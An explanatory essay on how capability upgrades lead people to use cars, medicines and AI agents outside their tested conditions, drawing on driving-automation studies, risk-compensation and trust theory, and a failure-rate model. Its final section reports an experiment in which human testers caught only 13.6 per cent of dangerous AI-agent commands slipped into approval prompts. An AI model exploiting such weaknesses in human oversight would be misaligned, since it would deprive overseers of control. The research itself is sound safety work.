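# How upgrades to deployed AI systems lead people to use them outside tested conditions

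## What it means to use a system outside its tested conditions

Volvo's S90 saloon has a feature called Pilot Assist, which steers the car towards the middle of its lane and keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Volvo intends it mainly for motorways and similar roads. During a research project in which volunteers drove the car, a software update improved the lane centring. Volunteers who drove the updated version had Pilot Assist on for 11 per cent of their miles on main roads other than motorways. Junctions are common on these roads, and Pilot Assist does not react to traffic lights or stop signs. The figure comes from *Is automation used where it's intended?* (2019), a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers.

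The general problem is older than driving automation. A maker tests a car, a medicine or a program under certain conditions and releases it. Later the product gains some ability, and people may start to use it in untested conditions without anyone having decided that they should. Evidence on how often this happens, and whether it does harm, is scattered across road safety, medicine and AI research.

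### The validated domain

A system's validated domain is the set of conditions in which someone has tested it and found that it works well enough. Using the system outside those conditions is out-of-domain use, whether or not the user knows it.

A system's measured accuracy depends on the mix of conditions in the test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the toy example of a program that tells cats from dogs and gets 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs right. If dogs make up a share *d* of the pictures, its accuracy is 95 − 10*d* per cent. A tester whose thousand pictures include 100 dogs will measure 94 per cent, and one with 900 dogs will measure 86. With the German ratio of about three dogs to four cats, the figure is 90.7. If the maker has promised 90 per cent, the program meets that figure only when dogs make up no more than half of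 the pictures. A customer who installs it in a dog kennel is therefore using it outside the validated domain, even though it has processed plenty of dog pictures before.

In driving automation, the nearest term is the operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a system or feature. These may include weather, place, time of day and the presence or absence of certain road features. An ODD describes the conditions a system was designed for, so developers still need to test the system in them. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that a self-driving vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions and detects when they no longer hold. Developers who cannot show this may have to narrow the conditions.

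A medicine's label describes the conditions for which the drug has been tested. In the United States, *21 CFR § 201.57* (2017) of the Code of Federal Regulations generally requires substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies for every use listed on the label. If the evidence supports the drug only in some patients, such as those with mild disease, the label must state that.

Off-label use means using a medicine or medical device for a purpose, patient group or dose that its authorisation does not cover. *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, a page for patients from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives as examples a chemotherapy used for a cancer it is not approved to treat, a capsule drug taken as a solution, and two tablets a day where the approved dose is one. Doctors may generally prescribe drugs off-label when they judge it medically appropriate,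 for instance when no approved drug exists for the disease. The regulator has not found the drug safe and effective for that use, but this does not mean it has found the drug unsafe. For devices, the British government guidance *Off-label use of a medical device* counts any use that departs from the manufacturer's instructions as off-label. Its examples include a temperature probe that staff put up a patient's nose, causing a significant nosebleed, and a diagnostic test run with the wrong software.

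The intended purpose of medical software or an AI product is what its maker says it is for, who should use it and in what setting. In medical and AI law, this purpose determines which duties apply. Under the EU AI Act's definition, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the intended purpose depends on the sales material as well as the instructions and technical documentation, so an advertisement can help to widen it. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids using its office assistant Copilot to filter job applications, but someone at a client company does it anyway. That company may have changed the system's intended purpose and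 taken on the duties of a provider of high-risk AI without realising it.

General-purpose AI models fit this scheme badly because their makers offer them for almost any use. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed extending the operational design domain (ODD) from cars to AI systems in general. Khlaaf argues that a car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city, and that aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs rather than aircraft in general. Without a defined ODD, a model has too many possible applications for anyone to assess its risk, so assessors should evaluate each intended use separately. It also follows that nobody can tell whether a given use is outside a model's domain until someone has defined that domain.

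### Level 2 and the levels above it

Pilot Assist is partial driving automation, or Level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale in *J3016* (2018), a standard from the American engineering society SAE. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, while a Level 2 system does both, but the driver must still watch the road and stay responsible. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task within its ODD. At Level 3 a driver must take over on request, at Level 4 the system can reach a safe stop by itself, and at Level 5 the ODD has no limits. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for approving Level 2 systems, accordingly allows only users of Level 3 to 5 systems to disengage from driving.

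SAE assigns levels by the role that designers gave the system, not necessarily by how well it performs. A Level 2 feature can therefore improve greatly and remain at Level 2, with the driver's duties unchanged. This also means that the driver's attention is one of the tested conditions. Someone who looks at a phone while Pilot Assist steers along a dry, empty motorway is using it outside the validated domain, even though the road is suitable.

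### Where a system is tested, recommended, able to run and in use

Much confusion about out-of-domain use comes from treating four sets of conditions as one. Pilot Assist shows how much these sets can differ. The entries below draw on IIHS's figures and two pages from Volvo's manuals. *Pilot Assist* is from the manual for the V90, the estate version of the S90, and *Pilot Assist limitations* is from the S90 manual.

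| Set of conditions | What settles it | Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|
| Where someone has tested the system | Trials by the maker and the authorities | The instructions contain advice and warnings, and no test results |
| Where the maker says to use it | The instructions | Highways and other major roads with clear lane lines; not city traffic, intersections, winding roads or slippery surfaces |
| Where it will technically run | Sensors and software | Steering help wherever it can read the lane, up to 140 km/h; no activation with a trailer plugged in |
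| Where people in fact use it | Drivers | After the update, 20 per cent of motorway miles and 11 per cent of miles on other main roads |

Instructions describe tested conditions in ordinary language, which can be vague. "Major roads" includes many roads with traffic lights, yet the same page tells drivers not to use the system at intersections, so a driver who uses it on such a road violates that instruction at every crossing. IIHS noted the same vagueness in manuals that say only "highway use". The UNECE rules are more precise, defining a highway as a road closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical separation between the two directions of traffic. Even so, the approval process cannot test every case on a track. The rules state that some operational cases are not directly assessed, and they rely on audits of the manufacturer's documents and monitoring of cars in service to compensate.

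Pilot Assist will run in some conditions that its instructions rule out, mostly because the car cannot sense them. The S90 manual tells drivers not to use the system with a heavy load or a trailer. A trailer plugs into the car's electrical system, which prevents Pilot Assist from starting. Volvo mentions no such block for a heavy load, and it leaves worn lane markings, winding lanes and bad weather largely to the driver's judgement, though the system may also switch itself off in them. Under the UN rules, a Level 2 system must stop assisting and tell the driver when it detects that it has passed one of its boundaries. If the system cannot detect a boundary, the maker must document this and justify to the authority why safety does not suffer. Those rules took effect in September 2024, five years after the Volvo study, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists an April 2026 proposal to amend the paragraphs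 on system boundaries.

Drivers choose where to use the system within the range of conditions in which it will run. Volvo's *Get to know Pilot Assist* suggests starting in calm motorway traffic and adds that after a while drivers will learn in which situations the feature can help them. This is sensible advice, but people learn such things by trying. A driver who tries the system on a road with junctions and has a quiet trip learns that it runs there, but very little about how often it fails. Drivers also differ widely in how much they use the automation. Some in the IIHS study never switched it on, while one with the updated S90 used Pilot Assist for 30 per cent of miles on main roads other than motorways.

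Using a system against its instructions is different from using it outside its tested conditions. A doctor may prescribe a drug for a disease in which good trials support it, although the company never applied for approval. This use is off-label but within the tested conditions. A driver who takes "highway use" to include a road that no tester considered has followed the manual but gone outside the tested conditions. Outsiders can usually read the instructions and sometimes observe the use, but they rarely see the full test record. Researchers mostly count departures from the instructions and treat them as a sign of use outside tested conditions, which will include some well-tested uses and miss some untested ones.

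### Reach, autonomy and tools

A capability extension is a change to a deployed system that adds reach, autonomy or access to tools.

Added reach means the system will work in more conditions. The first Pilot Assist steered at up to 30 mph by following the car in front. Automotive Fleet's *Volvo S90 to Feature Advanced Pilot Assist* reported that the second version would run at up to 80 mph with no car to follow. A cancer drug gains reach when a regulator approves it for a second type of tumour. An AI agent (a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task) gains reach when its developer moves it from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The update in the IIHS study is a borderline case because IIHS describes better lane centring but mentions no new roads or speeds.

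When a system gains autonomy, a person has fewer decisions to make. The UN rules distinguish between manoeuvres that the driver commands, those that the system proposes and the driver confirms, and those that the system starts after giving notice. An insulin pump gains autonomy if its software goes from suggesting a dose to delivering it. Users of AI coding agents can often make this kind of change themselves by turning on auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking them to confirm each step.

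Access to tools lets a system act in new ways. A lane-keeping feature might gain access to the navigation route and begin to take exits. A hospital program that drafts notes might get permission to enter prescriptions, and an agent that had only a calculator might get a web browser.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its ability. The essay defines autonomy as the extent to which the developer designed the agent to operate without the user's involvement, and sets out five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Its running example is a request for a research report on the use of generative AI, with the same model and tools at every level. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and calls on the agent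 for searches and summaries. An approver only supplies passwords and signs off consequential steps, and an observer has only an emergency off-switch. An agent's tools don't determine its autonomy either, since an agent with only a calculator can run all day unsupervised and one with many tools can stop to ask for feedback.

The argument holds for design but is weaker for measurement. The essay proposes finding an agent's level by running the agent on benchmark tasks with no help, then adding user involvement until it reaches a set score. A stronger model in an unchanged design would need less help and receive a higher level, so the measured level depends partly on capability.

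The essay also proposes certificates that state the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate, given its specifications and environment. A new tool that can alter a database, or a move to a new environment, could invalidate the certificate and require the developer to renew it. EU law has a related concept, "substantial modification", which the European Commission page defines as a change that the provider's initial assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Both address the problem that an extension enlarges the conditions in which a system will run on the day it ships, while the validated domain grows only when someone tests the new conditions. If the maker tests those conditions before release, using the system in them is not out-of-domain.

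### Three links of evidence

The claim that upgrades lead people into untested use, and so to harm, needs evidence that the system changed, that this changed where people use it, and that the new uses changed the resulting harm.

The Volvo study documents the first link. On the second, Reagan, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring adult drivers' use of Level 1 and 2 driving automation*, associated the update with a doubling of the mileage driven with Pilot Assist active on motorways and similar roads. IIHS reports a rise from 11 to 20 per cent of miles on those roads, where Volvo recommends the system. For other main roads, IIHS gives only the share after the update, so its figures don't show whether the update increased use there. The study also compared different groups of drivers, so some of the difference may come from the drivers rather than the update. Reagan and colleagues report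 potential misuse by some drivers on roads where the manuals advise caution, but they measured mileage, so their study does not establish the third link.

An upgrade can increase use outside tested conditions in two ways, which call for different remedies. Suppose a driving feature has been tested only on motorways, and drivers use it for 100 miles there and 10 miles on roads with junctions. If they use it for 200 and 20 miles after an upgrade, their untested miles double, but the untested share of their use stays at about 9%. If they instead use it for 100 and 30 miles, that share rises to about 23%. Exposure to risk increases in both cases, but people treat the upgrade as a reason to shift towards untested roads only in the second.

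Judging whether an upgrade caused harm also requires comparing the rate of harm with the system in those conditions to the rate without it. A crash on a road with junctions does not show that the upgrade did damage, because people also crash there when they steer for themselves. Similarly, for a patient who has exhausted the approved drugs, the alternative to an off-label prescription may be no treatment.

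Most sources provide evidence for one or two of the links between an upgrade, use outside tested conditions, and harm. Experimenters can change a system and watch what people do next, but they seldom run studies long enough to count injuries. Crash investigators, including those who have examined Tesla's Autopilot, start with the harm and can often establish where the system was running, but they can rarely tell from a single crash whether an upgrade had led the driver to use it there. Prescription records can cover millions of patients but still lack both a dated change in the product and a record of what happened to the patients.

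## Theories of why a better system gets used in untested settings

Economists, psychologists and sociologists have offered several explanations of why people use an improved product in conditions where nobody has tested it. The proposed causes are a feeling of safety, a run of good experiences, pressure to save money and effort, and a new use for the product. More than one can apply to the same product.

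### Risk compensation

In the mid to late 1960s the US government made seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, dual brakes and other safety features compulsory in cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts that the economist Sam Peltzman found no reduction at all in road deaths. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result in which he had most confidence, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) argued that the rules made accidents less harmful to drivers, who responded by taking more risks. By his analysis, extra deaths among people outside the cars cancelled out the gain for those inside.

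The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), arguing that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk a population is willing to accept. In his account, when driving feels safer than that level, people speed up or relax until the danger returns, and when it feels more dangerous, they take more care. Wilde, Robertson and Pless set out the case for and against the theory in *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*. Wilde's evidence includes countries that switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Drivers were more cautious at first and accidents fell, but only until drivers realised that the risks were lower than they had thought.

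If drivers respond to added safety by taking more risk, an upgrade that makes motorway trips safer could lead them to take more risk elsewhere, for instance by using the feature on a harder road. This should happen whether the upgrade makes failures rarer or only less harmful. Peltzman thought drivers had cancelled out the benefit of safety features including the energy-absorbing steering column, which does nothing to prevent a crash. Theories based on trust would not imply this effect for a better airbag, since it gives drivers no reason to think that the lane-keeping has improved.

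The size of the effect has been in dispute ever since. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that several researchers had found large reductions in occupant deaths from seat belts and federal design standards, while Peltzman had relied on trends in published death figures and economic variables. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found that the safety laws had done much to reduce deaths, with little or no sign that drivers had offset them. Because Garbacz used Peltzman's own model, his result is more damaging than one from a study using a different method would have been.

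Some compensation may still occur on a smaller scale. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, suggest that people fail to restore the old level of risk when they have no way to cancel the change. When drivers in a simulator had a way to cancel it, they overcompensated in specific driving behaviours. Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so the result is weak evidence of how far people would go on a real road. But users can freely choose where to switch a system on, so it remains plausible that they partly compensate through that choice, even though a complete offset across a whole country looks unlikely.

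### Over-reliance and trust

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) divided the ways people go wrong with automation into misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor a machine badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation, commonly after too many false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a job without regard for how this affects human performance. Misuse can also happen in a familiar setting, as when a driver watches the road less on the same motorway as before.

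Workload matters more in this account than in the others. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), review experiments in which people whose only task was to monitor a machine caught almost all of its failures. People who had other tasks as well did worse when the machine was highly reliable. To check whether the volunteers' inexperience or the unrealistically frequent faults explained this, the researchers repeated the work with experienced pilots and with rare faults, and found the same pattern. A more reliable version should therefore do the most damage where its users are busy, however dangerous they believe the task to be.

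People who call this over-reliance assume that there is a right amount of checking. If a system fails once in 10,000 tasks and each check takes a minute, finding one failure takes about 167 hours. The psychologist Neville Moray argued, in work that Lee and See cite, that people who seldom check may be striking the best balance between the effort of monitoring and the probability of failure. His argument is good in familiar conditions but weaker in untested ones, where people have no failure rate to weigh against that effort. It is also unclear whether trusting people are more careless. In one experiment, people who scored high on a scale of complacency detected 53.4 per cent of failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent.

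Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. It has high resolution when it changes with small differences in the system's ability, and high specificity when people judge each function separately and adjust their trust to the situation. A driver whose trust has low specificity judges the whole car by how it performs on motorways, and trusts it just as much on roads with junctions.

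Trust in automation tends to reinforce itself, because people usually have to rely on a system to see how it performs, and they rely more on systems they trust. They also monitor a trusted system less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. When performance changes, trust takes time to adjust. Lee and Moray modelled this lag with a first-order differential equation, in which a fault has its largest effect on trust immediately and a residual effect that fades exponentially. The model accounted for between 60 and 86 per cent of the variance in how much operators relied on the automation. By the same logic, a driver who leaves the motorway will for a while trust the car as much as they did on it.

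The order of events also matters under this theory. Fox and Boehm-Davis found that trust stayed higher when reliability started high and fell than when it started low and rose. Two people with the same upgraded system may therefore use it differently if one remembers a poor first version. Under risk compensation, that difference should disappear once both know how safe the system now is.

There is evidence that people can judge similar systems separately. In the laboratory studies that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But confidence in a system may not stay limited in the way that distrust did. The controllers were also separate devices, whereas a driver uses the same feature on every road. In a study of a navigation aid, errors reduced trust and reliance less among drivers in an unfamiliar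 city, who had less confidence in themselves, than among drivers in a city they knew. This suggests that people may rely most on a system in places where they are least able to judge it.

### Drift and the acceptance of warnings

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) deals with whole organisations, whereas the theories so far deal with how an individual responds to a product. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, observed that instructions never settle every detail of a job, so workers try out different ways of doing it within the limits of what is safe, affordable and bearable. Management pushes them towards cheaper ways, and their own workload pushes them towards easier ones. As a result, they are likely to migrate steadily towards the boundary of safe performance, which they may discover only by crossing it.

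His main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added equipment to the vessel, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and passenger managers let too many people aboard. Operations managers moved the ship to a port with a different berth and put the crew under time pressure. Each group was managing its own costs and could not see what the others had done to the ship's stability. Backup defences made this even harder to notice, because a breach of one has no visible effect while the others hold.

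In Rasmussen's view, use can spread beyond tested conditions without an upgrade, and without anyone feeling safer or trusting the system more, as long as it saves money or effort. If two hospitals have the same software, untested use should spread further in the one that is shorter of staff. An upgrade speeds up this spread by making untested use cheaper or easier. If the upgrade also widens the safety margin, people will probably adapt and use up the margin. Rasmussen warns that safety can get worse if the new design fails more abruptly at its limits. He cites studies in which drivers compensated for anti-lock brakes, but he rejects Wilde's explanation that drivers aim for a target level of risk. He thinks they stay close to the point of losing control because they respond to how the car handles.

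Rasmussen's theory is hard to refute. He drew support from court reports on disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, a sample that leaves out organisations that drifted harmlessly or did not drift. He also described research on aircraft carriers, whose crews stayed highly reliable through constant learning and overlapping duties, so pressure does not always lead to drift. He argued that researchers must analyse the control of each type of hazard separately. Researchers can therefore use his model to decide where to look for drift, but not to estimate its rate in any given product.

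The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her book on the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, which sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Each time, engineers worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it, once by adding heat-resistant putty. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning. Times Higher Education quotes Vaughan as saying that, to insiders, "[b]ehaviour that outsiders see as objectively deviant can become normal and acceptable".

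Vaughan's later chapter *System Effects* adds that NASA treated the shuttle as an operational vehicle although it was still experimental. Many parts showed anomalies on every mission, so neither the O-ring erosion nor the foam debris that preceded the loss of Columbia in 2003 looked like a signal of danger.

Rasmussen's drift can go unnoticed, because a broken defence may have no visible effect. Vaughan's process requires people to notice warnings, discuss them and carry on without disaster, so it cannot explain use that spreads without any reported faults. Where it does explain how a product spreads into untested use, the records should show a series of reported faults, each with a reason for carrying on, and a growing tolerance for the next one.

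Vaughan's account of the disaster differs from that of the press and the Rogers Commission, which investigated it. They had concluded that managers under schedule and budget pressure knowingly overrode engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters. According to Psych Safety's summary of her book, Vaughan concluded that nobody broke a rule or knowingly risked lives. She relied on documents, which are better evidence of what people wrote than of what they privately knew. In both accounts, engineers objected before the last launch. They were worried about the cold but did not have enough data to persuade the managers. People who object to an untested use will often lack enough data too.

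### Function creep

In function creep, a system's purpose expands. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as a change in a data-processing system's proper activity that transforms the system without people noticing and is therefore open to dispute. Each step looks like a continuation of the existing use, but together the steps change the system's purpose without the debate such a change deserves. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, gives the example of a system that controls workers' access to company grounds, which the company then uses to track attendance or check for face masks.

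In this example, the system can spread to a new purpose simply because the data already exist and whoever controls them finds another use for them, even if nobody feels safer or trusts the system more. Function creep should therefore depend more on the interests of owners and authorities than on the experience of users, and it should involve new purposes more than new places. A similar pattern in medicine is indication creep, the spread of a drug from its approved use to related ones.

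Kornweitz objects that the term implies repurposing is an exception, when it is normal for algorithmic systems because their makers build them for it. He also argues that harm can come before any technical change. When the UN World Food Programme announced a partnership with the data company Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the government would suspect them of passing data to American agencies. Palantir had no access to the personal data, but the possibility that it might gain access put the workers at risk.

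If repurposing is normal, function creep does not explain why one system spreads and another does not. In *Reassembling surveillance creep*, Bøge and Lauritsen studied the history of the Danish police's DNA database and found that surveillance expands only when the authorities, the people under surveillance, the law and the technology are sufficiently aligned, and that this alignment can be hard to get and to keep. That need for alignment constrains a police database, but a single user who turns on auto-approve for an AI agent needs far less cooperation from others.

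### How the overall failure rate can rise

An upgrade can improve a system in every setting and still make it fail more often overall. Let *q* be the share of tasks that lie outside the validated domain, *r_in* the failure rate inside the domain, and *r_out* the failure rate outside it. The failure rate per task is then

*R* = (1 − *q*) · *r_in* + *q* · *r_out*

This is a weighted average, like the accuracy of the program that tells cats from dogs. The following figures are invented.

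| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use outside the domain (*q*) | 5% | 15% |
| Failure rate inside (*r_in*) | 1% | 0.5% |
| Failure rate outside (*r_out*) | 10% | 8% |
| Overall failure rate (*R*) | 1.45% | 1.625% |

Suppose that before an upgrade, 95% of a system's uses are inside the tested domain, where it fails 1% of the time, and 5% are outside it, where it fails 10% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%. The upgrade lowers the two failure rates to 0.5% and 8%, but the share of uses outside the domain grows to 15%, so the overall rate rises to 0.85 × 0.5% + 0.15 × 8% = 1.625%. If people had gone on using the system as before, the overall rate would have fallen to 0.875%, so the shift towards untested tasks added 0.75 percentage points. A maker who tests only inside the domain would see the failure rate halve.

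The break-even share *q\** is the value of *q* at which the new overall rate equals the old one. Setting (1 − *q\**) × 0.5% + *q\** × 8% equal to 1.45% and solving gives

*q\** = (1.45 − 0.5) / (8 − 0.5) ≈ 12.7%

If less than 12.7 per cent of use falls outside the domain after the upgrade, the system fails less often than before. Eliminating every failure inside the domain would raise this limit only to about 18 per cent, while halving the failure rate outside it, from 8 to 4 per cent, would raise the limit to about 27 per cent. A developer who expects use to spread therefore gains more from work on the untested conditions than from further improvement in the tested ones.

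Most of the theories above are about *q*, the share of use outside the domain. Risk compensation, misplaced trust, drift and function creep can all increase it. If *q* is measured only by road or task, over-reliance can cause harm without changing it, because inattentive users catch fewer errors and both failure rates rise.

### What people would have done instead

The overall failure rate covers only the tasks that people give to the system, so it does not show how the extra tasks would have turned out otherwise. Suppose, in the same invented example, that people give the system 100 additional tasks from outside the domain and it fails on 8 per cent of them. If a person who fails 12 per cent of the time would otherwise have done those tasks, the wider use prevents 4 failures. If that person fails only 5 per cent of the time, the wider use adds 3.

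The system's failure rate rises from 1.45 to 1.625 per cent in both cases, so a regulator who saw only that rate could not tell whether people were better or worse off. If nobody would otherwise have done the tasks, the upgrade adds 8 failures and 92 completed tasks, and whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a failure is compared with the value of a success. People may also hand over the tasks they find hardest, so their average failure rate on all tasks can be a poor estimate of how often they would have failed at these.

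Theory does not supply two of the numbers this calculation needs. One is the size of the shift in *q*, which has to come from records of use before and after an upgrade. The other is *r_out*, which people have rarely measured because it applies to conditions that nobody has tested properly. In the example, with 15 per cent of use outside the domain, the upgrade raises the overall failure rate only if *r_out* is above about 6.8 per cent. Telling a true rate of 8 per cent from one of 6.8 per cent would take roughly 2,000 trials in the new conditions, and a maker who had run them would already have done much of the work of extending the validated domain.

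## Controlled experiments on how people respond to more capable systems

The Volvo study compared different groups of drivers, so other differences between the groups could have affected its results. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding who receives which system, or by giving each person both. Most such experiments have involved cars, and one of the earliest involved brakes.

### Anti-lock brakes

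Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels turning during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. In the early 1980s, when few cars had them, researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without them. Aschenbrenner and Biehl described the trial in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*. The trial tested a prediction of Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, that the brakes would prevent no accidents in the long run. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They identified six ways drivers compensated, such as paying less attention because they felt safer.

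Later accounts differ on the number of accidents. Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, reports no overall difference in crash rates, but different types of crash in the two groups. The crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented, so Evans, who worked for General Motors, thinks the brakes probably reduced harm overall. Pfafferott, in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design*, writes that drivers with anti-lock brakes had "rather more" accidents over the same mileage. Since neither account reports fewer crashes with the brakes, and the researchers assigned the cars at random, the trial is good evidence that drivers offset at least part of the benefit. But taxi drivers mostly go where their passengers ask, so the trial could not show whether better brakes lead people to drive on more difficult roads.

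Two later experiments gave opposite results. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2002) describes the first, in which Smiley and Rochford had 80 people drive on a closed course. Half had anti-lock brakes and heard an explanation of their benefits, and half of those also practised emergency stops. The drivers who had practised with anti-lock brakes drove faster on both wet and dry roads.

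Mazzae and colleagues ran the second experiment for the US road safety agency, NHTSA. Twelve commuters in Ohio each drove a Chrysler Concorde for one month with anti-lock brakes and one month without. The researchers disabled the anti-lock system by removing a fuse, hid every sign of it in the car, and told the drivers that the study was a test of recording equipment. The type of brake had no significant effect on speed, acceleration, steering, following distance or lane changes. Twelve drivers are too few to rule out a small effect, but the same method did detect differences between younger and older drivers.

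The results may differ because of what the drivers knew. Smiley and Rochford's drivers had just heard how good the brakes were, while the Ohio commuters had heard nothing about them. In a telephone survey for the same NHTSA programme, 18 per cent of drivers did not know whether their car had anti-lock brakes. According to Pfafferott's summary, an OECD expert group thought that drivers adapt to a safety measure when they notice it or know about it and can change their behaviour in response. The group considered adaptation especially likely when drivers get immediate feedback, and more likely to harm safety when the measure makes them feel safer or lets them drive in new situations. Anti-lock brakes give little feedback until someone brakes hard. Drivers can notice better lane centring whenever it is on, and it may make more roads seem usable. The Ohio result is therefore weak evidence that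 drivers would not adapt to better lane centring.

### Cruise control and partial automation

Adaptive cruise control keeps a set time gap to the vehicle ahead. Rudin-Brown and Parker (2004), in *Behavioural adaptation to adaptive cruise control (ACC)*, had 18 experienced drivers follow another vehicle around a test track. Each drove without the system and with it set to gaps of 1.4 and 2.4 seconds. With the system on, drivers completed more of an assigned second task, but they responded more slowly to hazards and kept a less steady position in the lane. These effects were stronger in drivers who scored high on a sensation-seeking scale.

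The drivers trusted the system more after using it, and a failure that the researchers simulated during the drives with the longer gap did not change their ratings. This is surprising if, as in Lee and Moray's model, a fault reduces trust most at the moment it happens. A single staged failure on a test track may not have worried the drivers much. They also did not choose when to use the system, so the experiment shows how they divided their attention once it was on. Other experiments have found changes in how people drive. Skottke and Huestegge (2014) cite one in which drivers with adaptive cruise control went faster, braked harder and let the gap to the vehicle ahead shrink further.

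A study of Level 2 automation around Salt Lake City had an unusually good control. Thirty people who had never used such a system commuted for six to eight weeks in a Tesla Model 3, Tesla Model S, Cadillac CT6, Volvo XC90 or Nissan Rogue. On one randomly chosen day a week, the researchers told them to leave the automation off, then compared video from that day with video from another day that week with similar weather. The people coding drivers' behaviour first watched with tape over part of the screen so they could not see whether the automation was on.

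The results depended heavily on whether drivers had chosen to drive manually or had been required to. Drivers texted more and showed more signs of fatigue with the automation on than when they had chosen to drive manually. But both differences disappeared when the comparison was with days when they had to drive manually, and the only activity that increased was listening to the radio. The researchers think this is because people tend to turn automation off in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks, when they also put their phones away. Without the days of required manual driving, they could easily have attributed the extra texting to the automation rather than to easier driving conditions.

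Drivers used the automation more than 70 per cent of the time, and this share did not change significantly over the weeks. Warnings to hold the wheel or watch the road became more frequent among the drivers who received them. Some drivers got more than one a minute and treated them as a nuisance. Smartphone use also rose week by week, but it rose on the days without automation too, so drivers may have been getting used to the car.

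These drivers used the automation less as conditions got worse, which counts against the idea that people use a system wherever it will run. But the researchers coded only the motorway part of each commute, so they could not tell whether anyone used the automation on other roads. They had also encouraged the volunteers to use it as often as they felt comfortable. The cars stayed the same throughout, so the study compares automation with no automation rather than an old version with a new one.

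Research published by VDA, the German car industry association, comes closer to testing an upgrade by comparing Level 2 systems that require hands on the wheel with ones that allow hands-free driving. With hands-free systems, drivers watched the road about as much or more, and they took no longer to intervene when the system reached its limits. The data also suggested no increase in foreseeable misuse. Carmakers have an interest in this result, and the finding on misuse applies only to cars that monitor where the driver is looking. If the result holds, drivers stayed attentive despite the extra autonomy because the maker added this monitoring at the same time.

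### Approving an AI agent's commands

AI agents that write software often ask the user to approve a command before they run it, so the user's attention is part of what keeps the system safe, as the driver's is at Level 2. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large experiment on how well users check these commands. Anthropic, the AI company that sells the Claude Code agent, published the results in August 2026 to support its decision to replace most approval prompts with an automated check.

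A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the experiment, on code that was not their own. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

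Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, caught the dangerous command, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The check blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers caught 6 that it missed. Requiring both approvals would therefore have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the automated check alone, and let 110 through.

Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline fits the older laboratory finding that busy people are poor at monitoring a machine that seldom fails. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If the vendor did not, the people who had reached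 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

The 89 per cent is also hard to interpret by itself, because a check that blocked every command would score 100, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the automated check blocked in this experiment. The testers had no project of their own to lose. A developer whose own database was at risk might read the prompts more carefully, though one working to a deadline might not, so the 13.6 per cent is a poor estimate of how often real users would catch such a command. The experiment does give good reason to doubt that a long series of prompts provides much protection. It can't show whether people give a more capable agent new kinds of work, because all the testers had the same approval task.

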